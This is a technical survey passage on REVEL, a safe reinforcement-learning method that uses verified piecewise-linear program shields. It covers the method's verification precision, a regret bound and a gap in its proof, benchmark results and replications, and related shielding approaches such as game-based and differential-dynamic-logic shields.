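For the car, we can write down all the safe rules. When $k$ is near 1, a rule is safe if and only if $b \le k - 0.1$. No such formula exists for most tasks, and Anderson says computing the whole set of safe rules in advance is intractable.

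For a robot with four state variables and two actions, each action needs four weights and a constant, so a rule has ten parameters. Dividing the range of each parameter into ten intervals gives ten billion boxes. In a descent of 100 steps, the verifier checks only the 100 boxes along the path, plus the larger ones that REVEL tried and trimmed on the way.

Using new boxes also lets the rule change much more than any single box would allow. Around $a = 0.8 - v$, the box with $k$ between 0.95 and 1.05 and $b$ between 0.75 and 0.85 is safe, because its worst corner just satisfies $b \le k - 0.1$. If the imitation loss is still lowest at $b = 0.85$, the rule reaches that value on the second step, one step later than it would have without clipping.

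When a verified box contains every possible step, nothing is clipped and the fit proceeds as if there were no safety requirement. This is nearly true of the lower half of the two-region program. No permitted acceleration can take the car from 0.5 to anywhere near 1 in one step, so the speed limit does not restrict the rule for that half. SafeAdapt, a later method, uses boxes of neural network weights in a similar way.

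### Precision lost to boxes

The rule $a = 0.85 - v$ was already safe, since it never takes the car above 0.95. REVEL clipped it because the box also contained rules with $k = 0.9$, which are unsafe when $b$ is 0.85. If the trimming had raised the lower limit on $k$ to 1 instead of lowering the limit on $b$, the whole range of $b$ up to 0.9 would have passed. The set of safe rules has a slanted edge, $b = k - 0.1$, which a box with sides parallel to the axes cannot match.

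The fit is worst for a rule on the edge, such as $a = 0.9 - v$. Moving along the edge to $a = 1 - 1.1v$ is safe, but any box containing both rules also contains $a = 1 - v$, which is unsafe. The descent therefore has to raise $k$ in one step and $b$ in the next.

Boxes of states cause a further loss. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) measured it for policies that balance a pole on a moving cart. These policies are decision trees, which also divide the states into regions but give each region a fixed action instead of a linear rule. In a single step, the boxes exceeded the exact set of next states by a median of at most 0.02% of its width. But when a box slightly overlaps a neighbouring region, the verifier has to split it at the boundary, and the extra piece continues under a different action. These pieces multiply over many steps. None of the 48 runs with VESPA ended with a proof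 for all 200 steps, and in 40 of them the verifier ran out of memory.

One alternative is the *zonotope*, a shape that is symmetric about its centre and can have slanted sides, so it can record that two variables rise together. A linear step turns one zonotope into another exactly. Cutting a zonotope at the border of a region usually leaves pieces that aren't zonotopes, so the tool has to enlarge each piece into one. Linear steps are usually inexact for boxes, but a decision tree divides a box exactly because each cut tests a single variable. REVEL's planes can be slanted, and a slanted cut leaves pieces that have to be enlarged into boxes.

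The loss isn't always serious. On a second task, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, König and colleagues used zonotopes and divided the starting positions into small intervals. Of the intervals without a proof, 98.6% contained a real run that failed to reach the goal, so nearly all the failed proofs were due to faults in the policy.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) attributes the trade-offs between precision, expressivity and scalability to the goal of computing shields fully automatically. Its method instead has people prove a controller safe with an interactive theorem prover, then extracts the shield from that controller. Interactive proofs would be hard to fit into REVEL's loop, which needs a proof for a new program several times in each training run.

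### More regions, more work

More regions let a program follow the network more closely but make it harder to verify. If a box of states straddles a border at every step, it splits in two each time, and after 20 steps there can be about a million pieces. The real number may be far lower, because verifiers can discard pieces that lie inside others, as VESPA's verifier does. A reviewer of the paper by Anderson and colleagues asked whether piecewise linear shields could work at all when the state has many variables, since there would be many regions.

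REVEL's pseudocode and text differ on how fast the number of regions can grow. In the pseudocode, every cut applies to the program that entered the projection, so each projection adds at most one region, and the five projections in a training run add at most five. The text describes repeated refinement, in which cuts build on one another, so a single projection could add many regions. Either way, most cuts require new proofs for two rules, and the meta-review of Anderson and colleagues' paper lists the time needed for policy updates as a major drawback.

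Anderson acknowledges that learning algorithms can handle much more complex systems than the verification tools can. The last system in his thesis therefore replaces the program with a second neural network and the proof with an estimate of how risky each action is. This scales further but gives a weaker safety guarantee. A later system, VELM, instead keeps linear rules but lets them change over time rather than by region.

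### A local search

Projection improves the current program, so it may miss a better one that is quite different. Suppose a robot can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the rules halfway between steer it into the obstacle. Any box containing both a left-hand rule and a right-hand rule also contains these unsafe rules, so REVEL would have to trim it. There may be a safe path between the two rules, perhaps through rules that make the robot stand still, but following it would first make the program a worse imitation of the network, and gradient descent avoids that.

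The network is also unlikely to guide training toward the right-hand route, because it trains inside the left-hand program's invariant, which may contain few of the states on that route. The choice a person makes when writing the first program can therefore persist throughout training.

The regions also depend on chance. REVEL tries a limited number of planes, and a cut at a speed of 0.1 would be of little use for a network that changes its behaviour at 0.8. Keeping the best of several attempts reduces this problem, but gradient descent adjusts only the rules, not the positions of the cuts.

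### Too simple to copy the network

A network built from relu functions is piecewise linear, and it can have far more pieces than any program REVEL could verify. Each neuron is either on or off in a given state, and while the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network's output is a linear function of the state. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted these pieces in policies with 32 to 192 neurons, trained to make simulated bodies walk, run or swim. The number of borders between pieces along random straight lines through the state space was roughly proportional to the number of neurons. A program with five or ten pieces cannot match such a policy exactly.

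The program may not need a separate rule for every piece of the network, because neighbouring pieces can have almost identical rules. Cohan and colleagues also trained networks to imitate finished policies, and these copies passed through far fewer pieces during an episode. Their paths through the state space were shorter too, but that explains only part of the difference, because they also crossed fewer borders between pieces per unit of distance. The measurements don't show how few pieces a good copy could have.

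Another of REVEL's reviewers found piecewise linear programs too limited as the only example of the method. This limitation matters less than it would if the program had to drive the car, because in a mixed policy the network does most of the driving and the program mainly contributes its invariant. Suppose a trained network accelerates fully up to a speed of 0.8 and then eases off to hold 0.9. The rule $a = 0.9 - v$ copies it poorly. At a speed of 0.5, the rule's acceleration is only 0.4, while the network's is 1. But the rule's invariant is $[0, 1]$, and the monitor lets the network accelerate fully up to a speed of 0.89, which allows everything this network does.

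The two-region program matches the same network's actions much more closely, and REVEL selects programs by that match, so it would choose this one. But the program's invariant, computed from the starting speeds, ends at 0.95, so the monitor would allow full acceleration only up to 0.84. A closer match can therefore leave the network less room to explore.

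## REVEL's performance guarantee and its assumptions

REVEL's proofs keep the agent safe, but they don't show whether the cycle of lifting, updating and projecting leads to better programs. Anderson and colleagues therefore prove a bound on how much worse REVEL's programs are, on average, than the best safe program. The theorem builds on an optimization method called *mirror descent* and on PROPEL, which had already applied that method to policies.

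### Mirror descent over policies

Suppose the car may use only programs of the form $a = b - v$, and its cost falls as $b$ rises. The safe programs are those with $b \le 0.9$. Gradient descent with a constraint first takes a step that lowers the cost but ignores the constraint, say from $b = 0.7$ to $b = 1$. The projection step then moves $b$ to the nearest safe value, 0.9, and the two steps repeat.

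Mirror descent lets the user choose what "nearest" means. The user picks a bowl-shaped function $R$ and measures how far $u$ is from $v$ by the *Bregman divergence*

$$D_R(u, v) = R(u) - R(v) - \langle \nabla R(v),\, u - v\rangle,$$

which is the height of $R$ at $u$ above the flat surface that touches $R$ at $v$. With $R(u) = \tfrac12 u^2$ this is $\tfrac12(u-v)^2$, and mirror descent becomes ordinary gradient descent with projection.

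In PROPEL and REVEL, the thing that moves is a whole policy instead of a single number. With the simplest $R$, the divergence between two policies is half the average squared difference between their actions. The programs $0.9 - v$ and $0.5 - v$ differ by 0.4 at every speed, so their divergence is 0.08. Round $t$ of the method starts from the program $g_{t-1}$ and computes

$$\nabla R(h_t) = \nabla R(g_{t-1}) - \eta\,\widehat{\nabla} J(g_{t-1}), \qquad g_t \approx \arg\min_{g} D_R(g, h_t),$$

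where $\eta$ is the step size, $\widehat{\nabla} J$ is a gradient estimated from recorded runs, and $g$ ranges over the permitted programs. For the simplest $R$, the first formula just subtracts a multiple of the estimated gradient from the old program. The result $h_t$ is usually not a permitted program, and the projection finds one close to it.

### PROPEL: the same cycle without safety

PROPEL (Verma, Le and colleagues, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) runs this cycle with no safety requirement. Its mixed policy adds the outputs of the program and the network, $h(s) = g(s) + f(s)$, whereas REVEL's chooses between them. To project the mixed policy, PROPEL uses DAgger to gather examples of the policy's actions and searches for a program that reproduces them.

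The main experiment used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The programs read 29 sensors and control steering, acceleration and braking. They combine standard PID controllers, which react to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. One accelerator program that PROPEL found has a single condition, aiming for an engine-speed reading of 0.45 close to the centre of the track and 0.39 elsewhere.

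Verma and colleagues trained 25 times on each of five tracks. They compared PROPEL with the hand-written program it started from, networks trained by DDPG (a widely used policy gradient algorithm), and NDPS, an earlier method that copies a trained network into a program once. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs whose policy crashed. A dash means more than half crashed.

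| Track | Starting program | DDPG network | NDPS program | PROPEL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | – (68%) | – (68%) | 125 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | 403 (0%) | – (92%) | – (92%) | 257 (16%) |

PROPEL's programs were much faster than the one they started from and beat NDPS on every track. Part of the advantage over NDPS came from the starting program. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks instead, it still produced faster programs than NDPS on the three easier tracks, which suggests that repeating the cycle helps. But on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, its programs crashed exactly as often as the networks had.

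Verma and colleagues also tested each policy on the four tracks it had not trained on. PROPEL's programs usually finished a lap in 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test tracks, and the networks did so in 2. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs coped better with new tracks because they drove more slowly. They trained 30 networks on G-Track with half the usual reward for speed. Only 13 learned to complete the track, but about 70% of those could also drive E-Road, where networks trained with the usual reward had all crashed. PROPEL's results are therefore better evidence that the cycle works than that programs are especially robust.

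PROPEL's cars still crashed during training, though far less often than DDPG's. REVEL reuses PROPEL's mathematical analysis and adds the monitor, the shield and the verified projection to prevent crashes.

### What the bound says

The theorem concerns *regret*, the difference between the average cost of the programs $g_1, \dots, g_T$ and the cost of the best safe program $g^*$. If five programs take the car 60, 40, 30, 26 and 24 steps to finish the road, and the best safe program takes 20, the average is 36 and the regret is 16. The last program is only 4 steps worse than the best, but the early ones count too. Anderson and colleagues' bound is

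$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(g_t)\Big] - J(g^*) = O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1T + \varepsilon} + \beta + L_J\,\zeta\Big).$$

$T$ is the number of rounds of the cycle, not the number of steps a safety proof covers. The $O$ notation omits constant factors, such as the largest distance between two policies.

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradient estimate fluctuates because it is computed from a limited number of runs. Verma and colleagues note that, in the worst case, $\sigma$ grows exponentially with episode length.

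The projection error $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the program that REVEL finds and the safe program closest to the mixed policy. A program can be a poor copy of the network and still have an $\varepsilon$ of zero if no safe program is closer. For PROPEL, Verma and colleagues show that collecting more examples reduces this error. In REVEL, the boxes, the cuts and the local search also contribute error, which more examples do not remove.

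The bias $\beta$ is a systematic error in the gradient estimate that more training rounds do not change. The last term has a similar effect. The intervention rate $\zeta$ bounds the probability that the shield acts at any step, and $L_J$ bounds how fast the cost gradient can change between policies. When the shield acts, the agent learns nothing about the action the network proposed, so frequent interventions distort the gradient.

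Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. After the five shield updates used in the experiments, the first term is $\sqrt{0.2 + 0.05} = 0.5$. Halving it would take 80 rounds, and no number of rounds could bring it below $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. Because the bound hides constants, these figures don't measure performance directly, but they show that extra rounds soon help less than better projections would. Anderson's statement that mirror descent converges to the optimal symbolic policy under certain assumptions holds only if the projection error, the bias and the intervention rate all vanish.

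The short formula is also misleading about noise. For the simplest $R$ and programs at most a distance of 1 apart, the detailed bound in PROPEL's appendix becomes

$$\frac{1/T + \varepsilon}{\eta} + \eta\,(\sigma^2 + G^2) + \beta,$$

where $G$ is the largest size the true gradient can have. Longer steps shrink the first part, because each round makes more progress relative to its projection error. They enlarge the second, because the policy moves further in an imperfect direction. The best step size makes the first two parts add up to $2\sqrt{(\sigma^2 + G^2)(1/T + \varepsilon)}$. Even with no noise at all, this doesn't vanish, although the short formula suggests that it would. Less noise helps until $\sigma$ is small compared with $G$, and hardly at all after that.

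### A gap in the proof, and a repair

The term with $\zeta$ comes from Lemma 1 of Anderson and colleagues' paper. Mirror descent needs the gradient $\nabla_H J$ over all mixed policies, which includes the effect of changing the program, but REVEL uses $\nabla_F J$, which covers only the network. The lemma is supposed to show that the two gradients are close when the shield rarely acts.

Let $Z$ be 1 when the network acts and 0 when the shield does. By a standard theorem about policy gradients, $\nabla_H J$ is the average of a quantity $X$, which combines the long-term cost of the chosen action with the change in the policy that would make that action more likely. The network's gradient is the same average with the shield's steps counted as zero:

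$$\nabla_H J = \mathbb{E}[X], \qquad \nabla_F J = \mathbb{E}[ZX] = \mathbb{E}[Z]\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \mathrm{Cov}(Z, X).$$

The product $\mathbb{E}[Z]\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ approaches $\nabla_H J$ as interventions become rare, so the problem is the covariance. The proof bounds the covariance by $c\sqrt{B}$, using only the fact that the variance of $Z$ is at most 1. Here $B$ bounds the variance of $X$ and $c$ is a constant. This term doesn't depend on $\zeta$, but the final line of the proof drops it and gives the difference between the gradients as $O(L_J\zeta)$. The printed argument therefore allows a fixed difference even when the shield never acts, although the two gradients are identical in that case.

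Anderson's thesis repeats the argument. SPICE, a later system by Anderson and colleagues, has a similar bound with extra terms for errors in its learned model, and the SPICE paper cites the lemma without a new proof. None of the conference reviews of the REVEL paper mentions the gap, and one reviewer admitted not checking the appendix carefully.

The following repair is an original calculation that appears in none of these works. It keeps the proof's two formulas for the gradients but subtracts one from the other directly, without splitting off a covariance. If $X$ never exceeds $M$ in size, then

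$$\|\nabla_H J - \nabla_F J\| = \|\mathbb{E}[(1 - Z)X]\| \le M\,\mathbb{E}[1 - Z] \le M\zeta.$$

Only the steps on which the shield acts contribute to the difference, and they make up at most a fraction $\zeta$ of all steps. For example, suppose the policy has one parameter, $X$ lies between −10 and 10, and the shield acts on 1% of steps. The variance of $X$ can be as high as 100, so the printed argument gives a bound of only 10 on the covariance, while the direct calculation gives a bound of 0.1 on the whole difference.

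The repair needs no new assumption, since the original proof already includes an argument that $X$ is bounded. It restores a term proportional to $\zeta$, but with $M$ in place of $L_J$. $M$ may be very large because $X$ contains the gradient of the logarithm of an action's probability, and the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$. The theorem assumes that every action the policy can take has a probability above some fixed $\delta$, so this factor can approach $1/\delta$, or 1,000 if $\delta$ is 0.001. The proof in the thesis wrongly bounds this factor by 1.

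### Assumptions that robots and cars break

The theorem assumes that the cost is *convex*, meaning that the average of two policies never costs more than the average of their costs. A convex cost has no local traps, where every small change raises the cost although a better policy exists elsewhere. Verma and colleagues also credit convexity with preventing the round-to-round accumulation of errors that occurs in other analyses of this kind.

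This assumption fails for a robot that can safely pass an obstacle on either side. If one program steers left with an action of −1 and the other steers right with +1, their average is 0 and the robot hits the obstacle. If the cost function penalizes collisions heavily, the average policy has a higher cost than either program.

The same example shows that the set of safe programs is not convex, although the analysis of the projection step requires convexity. For PROPEL, Verma and colleagues suggest allowing random choices between programs. If a robot tosses a coin once before setting off and then follows either the left-hand or the right-hand program throughout, it is safe, and its expected cost is the average of the two programs' expected costs. But REVEL's projection looks for a single deterministic program.

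PROPEL's results give some reason to doubt that the cost is convex in practice. With a convex cost, a poor starting point can slow learning but can't leave it stuck at a suboptimal solution. In TORCS, the starting point largely determined whether PROPEL could finish the two hardest tracks. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the instability of DDPG, which may be the explanation, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the cost is convex.

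Anderson and colleagues also assume that the mixed policies form a vector space, so adding any two policies or multiplying one by any number gives another mixed policy. This suits PROPEL, whose mixed policies are sums. In REVEL, the monitor's choice between network and program replaces the sum, but the assumption remains. Adding the robot's two safe programs gives 0, which causes a collision, just as averaging them does. Multiplying the car's cautious program $a = -v$ by −1 gives $a = v$, which speeds the car up more the faster it goes. Starting from 0.1 in still air, the car passes the limit on the 25th step.

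The theorem also requires the set of mixed policies to be bounded, which contradicts the previous assumption. A vector space with more than one member contains arbitrarily large multiples of some policy, so it cannot be bounded. Anderson and colleagues presumably mean a bounded, convex region inside a vector space, which would be consistent. But REVEL's safe policies don't always form such a region, as the robot's left-hand and right-hand policies show.

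Finally, the theorem assumes that the gradient of the cost over mixed policies exists and changes smoothly, but the paper's description of the algorithm does not assume that the gradient exists. Verma and colleagues draw a distinction that partly resolves this conflict. The cost may change smoothly with a program's actions even if it has no gradient with respect to the numbers written in the program, such as the position of a cut.

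However, REVEL's update step changes the network, and the monitor can turn a tiny change in the network's proposed action into a large change in the action taken. At a speed of 0.05, the cautious program's monitor accepts a proposed acceleration of 0.4, which takes the car to 0.09 in still air. It rejects 0.41, and the program then slows the car to 0.045. Randomness in the network's actions would smooth out the jump in the average cost, but the gradient could still change very sharply near the monitor's limit.

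The analysis also treats each round as a single gradient step from the current program, but REVEL takes many steps on the network before it projects. The theorem gives no limit on how far those steps may go.

### Which policy the bound covers

Even if every assumption held, the bound would apply to the average of the programs $g_t$. The algorithm returns the last mixed policy, $h_T$, and the theorem does not relate its performance to that average. The returned policy may be much better, since its network can accelerate harder than the program, or worse, since a noisy gradient step can damage a network that was driving well.

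The theorem also compares REVEL only with $g^*$, the best safe program, rather than with the best safe policy of any kind. A neural network might do better than any short list of linear rules.

The safety guarantee holds even if the cost isn't convex, the policies don't form a vector space, or the gradient is inaccurate. In those cases the car may never learn to drive fast, but the monitor and the program still keep it within the speed limit. Evidence that REVEL also learns good policies has to come mainly from experiments.

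## REVEL's experiments: violations, performance and computing time

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. They wanted to know how much safer it is than ordinary learning algorithms, how much that safety reduces performance, and whether replacing the verified program during training is worthwhile.

### Ten small control tasks

Four of the tasks resemble the car example. In *road*, a car must reach a given position on a straight line without breaking a speed limit, and *road-2d* is the same problem in two dimensions. The *noisy-road* and *noisy-road-2d* tasks add random disturbances.

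In two other tasks, a robot must cross a plane to a goal without touching an obstacle. In *obstacle*, the obstacle is to one side of the direct route and endangers the robot only while it is still exploring, while in *obstacle2* it is between the start and the goal, so the robot has to learn a way around it (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

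In *mountain-car*, an underpowered car must get up a hill without falling off the other side. In *acc* (adaptive cruise control), a car must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, while the lead car may change its speed at any time. *Pendulum* is a classic control problem with a limit on how the pendulum may move, and in *car-racing* a car must drive without entering forbidden states.

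Anderson and colleagues trained each method on each task with five random seeds, for 100,000 to 400,000 steps. REVEL replaced its program five times in each run. The safety property for each task covered a bounded number of steps, and the verifier used the hand-written, piecewise linear models described earlier.

### The baselines

DDPG, the policy gradient algorithm from the PROPEL experiments, has no safety mechanism of its own. Anderson and colleagues added a penalty for violations to its reward.

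Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) caps the expected total of unsafe behaviour. At each update, it looks for a nearby policy that improves performance while keeping the estimated total under the cap. Anderson and colleagues lowered the cap from 25 to 1, which makes CPO stricter but still allows some violations.

The last baseline is a version of REVEL that keeps its first program throughout training. It has the same monitor and starting point as full REVEL, so any difference in performance should come from replacing the program. Anderson and colleagues use this variant to represent earlier methods with fixed shields, which they did not run.

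### Violations during training

The table gives the average number of safety violations per training run, starting with the task on which CPO had the most.

| Task | CPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 9,906 | 92.4 |
| noisy-road | 8,526.4 | 1,130.4 |
| acc | 673 | 4 |
| obstacle2 | 118.6 | 96 |
| road-2d | 70.8 | 113.4 |
| car-racing | 22.4 | 4,956.2 |
| mountain-car | 3.6 | 0 |
| obstacle | 1.0 | 12.4 |
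| noisy-road-2d | 0 | 107.4 |
| road | 0 | 0 |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety property on eight of the ten tasks. No run lasted more than 400,000 steps, so CPO's 9,906 violations on pendulum average at least one every 40 steps. Of the two, only CPO is designed for safety, but it had more violations than DDPG on five tasks and fewer on four.

CPO's counts also vary widely between experiments. Anderson and colleagues ran it on the same ten tasks for their SPICE paper, with a different implementation and nine seeds, and recorded no violations on noisy-road but 2,374 on mountain-car. The table is good evidence that these algorithms can be very unsafe during training, but its individual figures are not a reliable measure of how unsafe CPO is on a given task.

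A NeurIPS reviewer wondered whether a large enough penalty for unsafe states would make REVEL unnecessary. DDPG violated safety constraints despite its penalty. When Banerjee and colleagues trained agents to reach goals among moving obstacles, those under harsh penalties quickly learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

The table has no column for REVEL because its safety claim rests on the proof. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for REVEL's violation count and supposed that it would be all zeros. It probably would be, but counting violations would still have been a useful check on the software, because the proof assumes that the code applies the monitor correctly and that the simulator always stays within the worst-case model. The proof also covers only a bounded number of steps.

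### Performance

Anderson and colleagues compared costs during training, where a lower cost is better. They judged REVEL competitive with DDPG or better on seven of the ten tasks, including car-racing, where REVEL did much better and DDPG had thousands of violations. They judged REVEL slightly worse on two tasks and gave no verdict on the remaining one.

REVEL performed better than CPO on four tasks and slightly worse on two. CPO did especially badly on car-racing and on noisy-road, where it also committed thousands of safety violations.

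REVEL beat the fixed shield on four tasks, by a wide margin on noisy-road and mountain-car. Replacing the program brought no reported advantage on the other six. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the fixed shield had clearly won on mountain-car and asked for an explanation. Most likely, the reviewer misread the plots by taking higher curves to be better. The plots show cost, so lower is better, and another reviewer had asked for labels on the axes.

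In plots of individual trajectories on obstacle2, every trained policy heads around the forbidden box in the middle, but DDPG's cuts the corner and enters it. With the fixed shield, the robot stays out, but its path bends sharply where the shield takes over. REVEL's path is smooth. CPO's final policy also reaches the goal safely, but it committed an average of 118.6 violations during training.

In the one journey pictured for acc, all the policies first speed up to close the gap and then slow down. The car with the fixed shield brakes earliest. REVEL's car gets close faster and brakes later but still avoids the lead car, while the DDPG and CPO cars crash. DDPG averaged only four violations per training run on this task, so its crash may not be typical.

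### Computing time

The main drawback of REVEL's guarantee is the computing time it adds. The table shows the published times, converted from seconds to minutes. The last column is the time spent on shield updates divided by five, the number of new programs in each run.

| Task | Network training | Shield updates | Share spent on shields | Time per new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 32 | 89 | 73.7% | 18 |
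| road | 16 | 157 | 90.8% | 31 |
| road-2d | 17 | 325 | 95.1% | 65 |
| noisy-road | 16 | 213 | 93.0% | 43 |
| noisy-road-2d | 16 | 425 | 96.5% | 85 |
| obstacle | 72 | 464 | 86.5% | 93 |
| obstacle2 | 73 | 361 | 83.2% | 72 |
| pendulum | 22 | 1.9 | 8.0% | 0.4 |
| acc | 18 | 0.9 | 4.9% | 0.2 |
| car-racing | 73 | 265 | 78.5% | 53 |

Anderson and colleagues put the average share of time spent on shields at 87%. This average covers the eight slow tasks and excludes pendulum and acc. Averaging the percentages for all ten tasks gives 71%. Adding up the minutes for all ten tasks gives 87% again, because the slow tasks account for nearly all the time.

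The REVEL paper attributes the fast shield updates on pendulum and acc to relatively simple safety properties, which let the verifier find safe programs quickly. That can't be the whole explanation, because road's property is a speed limit, about as simple as a property can be, yet its shield updates took 168 times as long as those for acc.

Extending the task from a line to a plane roughly doubled the time for shield updates, both with and without noise, and hardly affected the time for network training. Noise added about a third to the shield update time. Doubling is a mild increase for a method whose computing time is expected to rise sharply with the number of variables, but two pairs of tasks are too few to show a trend.

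On seven of the tasks, REVEL took more than half an hour to produce one new program. Existing tools had failed to verify a single network in half an hour, but the two figures measure different things, because REVEL's time covers fitting and proving a whole series of candidate rules.

A reviewer asked for computing times and a comparison with those of a fixed shield. The published table doesn't include the comparison, but it can be estimated from the table because a run that never replaces its program skips the shield updates. If network training takes about the same time either way, replacing the program made training take about 4 times as long on mountain-car and 14 times as long on noisy-road, the two tasks where it helped most, and 28 times as long on noisy-road-2d. On acc, where replacing the program lets the car follow more closely, it added only about 5% to the training time.

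### How timid was the first shield?

The comparison with a fixed shield depends heavily on the hand-written initial program. In the car example, with the same learning algorithm, replacing the timid program $a = -v$ would look like an enormous improvement, while replacing $a = 0.9 - v$ would gain almost nothing.

REVEL's large gains on noisy-road and mountain-car therefore show that it can improve on a restrictive first program, but not that it beats the best fixed shield, such as one that permits every action from which the agent can still stay safe. On tasks where updating brought no advantage, the first program may already have permitted the actions the network needed, or the projections may have failed to permit more. Publishing how the invariant changed over the five updates would help distinguish these explanations.

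The test also favoured REVEL in other ways. The tasks are small. The road task has two state variables, position and speed, and a robot on a plane has four. All the training was in simulation, and Anderson and colleagues wrote the worst-case models from the physics of the simulated tasks. The models were therefore correct by construction, and no agent met a disturbance outside the range its model allowed for. Nobody could be so sure of a model of a real vehicle. Running REVEL in a simulator with slightly stronger gusts than the verifier assumed would have shown how quickly the protection fails, without any new theory or equipment.

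### Running REVEL again

Banerjee and colleagues came closest to replicating the experiments, running the existing REVEL code on five of the ten tasks. Their work isn't fully independent, since Isil Dillig worked on both papers. They wanted to compare REVEL with their new method, DMPS, and with the older Model Predictive Shielding (MPS). MPS accepts an action only if a simulation shows that a backup policy could still bring the agent to safety afterwards.

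This table gives the average return over five seeds at the end of training, with REVEL's standard deviation in brackets. Higher numbers are better because Banerjee and colleagues replaced REVEL's cost functions with more standard rewards.

| Task | REVEL | MPS | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | −41.6 (52.7) | 8.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| obstacle2 | 9.3 (21.1) | −1.8 | 20.2 | 33.0 |
| mountain-car | 11.4 (34.1) | 85.1 | 81.2 | 9.6 |
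| road | 9.7 (16.4) | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| road-2d | 11.2 (16.5) | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

These results are much worse for REVEL than the original ones. On road, the easiest task, every other method reached 22.7, while REVEL averaged less than half that. The standard deviations suggest that some of its runs learned the task and others failed. Banerjee and colleagues write that MPS and DMPS consistently outperformed REVEL, but REVEL did better than MPS on obstacle2.

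Part of the gap may come from differences in set-up. The new rewards could need different training settings from the original costs. DMPS also builds on TD3, a refinement of DDPG, and relies on an exact model with a single next state for each action, while REVEL has to guard against a set of possible next states. Still, REVEL fails on road when the reward changes, so it is less dependable than it appeared in the original experiments.

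The rerun also partly answers a question from the NeurIPS reviews about how often the network is in control. After training, REVEL's shield acted 33.8 times per episode on obstacle2, which is at least 17% of the steps, since an episode lasts at most 200. It acted 4 times per episode on obstacle and on mountain-car, 0.8 times on road and never on road-2d. The error in the performance bound grows with the share of steps on which the shield acts, so the theory fits obstacle2 poorly. Banerjee and colleagues report no violation count for REVEL either.

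A shielded agent can stay safe without learning anything. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) tested a different shielding method on a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables. The robot stayed safe throughout, but only because the shield acted at every step, so the network never controlled it.

Banerjee and colleagues also built eight tasks with moving obstacles, including one with the goal inside a rotating wall that has a gap. They did not test REVEL on these because a worst-case model of such an environment is hard to write. Tasks with the same names as REVEL's are still in use. Goodall trained agents on versions of five of them, but compared the new method with MPS, DMPS and CPO rather than with REVEL.

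## Shields proved before training, fixed and adaptive

The fixed shield in REVEL's experiments was a hand-written program with an invariant computed around that program's behaviour. Other researchers build fixed shields by working out, before training, which actions are safe in each state and letting the agent choose any of them. Such a shield can permit so much from the start that replacing it would gain nothing.

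### Safety as a game

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can find the safe actions on its own. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The environment may make any move a simplified model allows, and the agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The *winning region*, $W$, is the set of all states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every next state the model allows is in $W$.

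Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent has to learn when to refill it so that the heater uses little energy. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The valve must keep each new setting for three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain before the valve may open again.

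This shield blocks as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it rejects an action only if some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far would make that action risky, whatever the agent did afterwards.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can combine safety with this minimal interference once the safety requirement allows some probability of failure. Suppose the probability of failure may be at most 0.5, and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit. If the shield permits the fatal action in both rooms, an agent that takes it in both will fail with certainty. If the shield blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

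### Proving a list of permitted actions safe

A train's position and speed are continuous, so nobody can list its states as they can a water tank's. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer instead use *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems in which a computer acts at intervals and the physical world changes continuously in between. They call their method *justified speculative control*.

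An expert writes a controller that lists options, each with a condition, instead of choosing one. The expert then proves a formula of the form

$$\text{init} \to [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}.$$

It means the system stays safe if it starts in a state satisfying "init", however many times the controller takes any permitted option ("ctrl") and the physics then runs ("plant"). KeYmaera X, a program for building such proofs, checks every step of the proof. A related tool turns the controller's conditions into the monitor, so the agent only has to evaluate some arithmetic before it acts.

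*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* illustrates this with a train at position $x$ and speed $v$ that must stop by position $e$. At intervals of at most $T$ seconds, it chooses between braking at rate $B$ and accelerating at rate $A$. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

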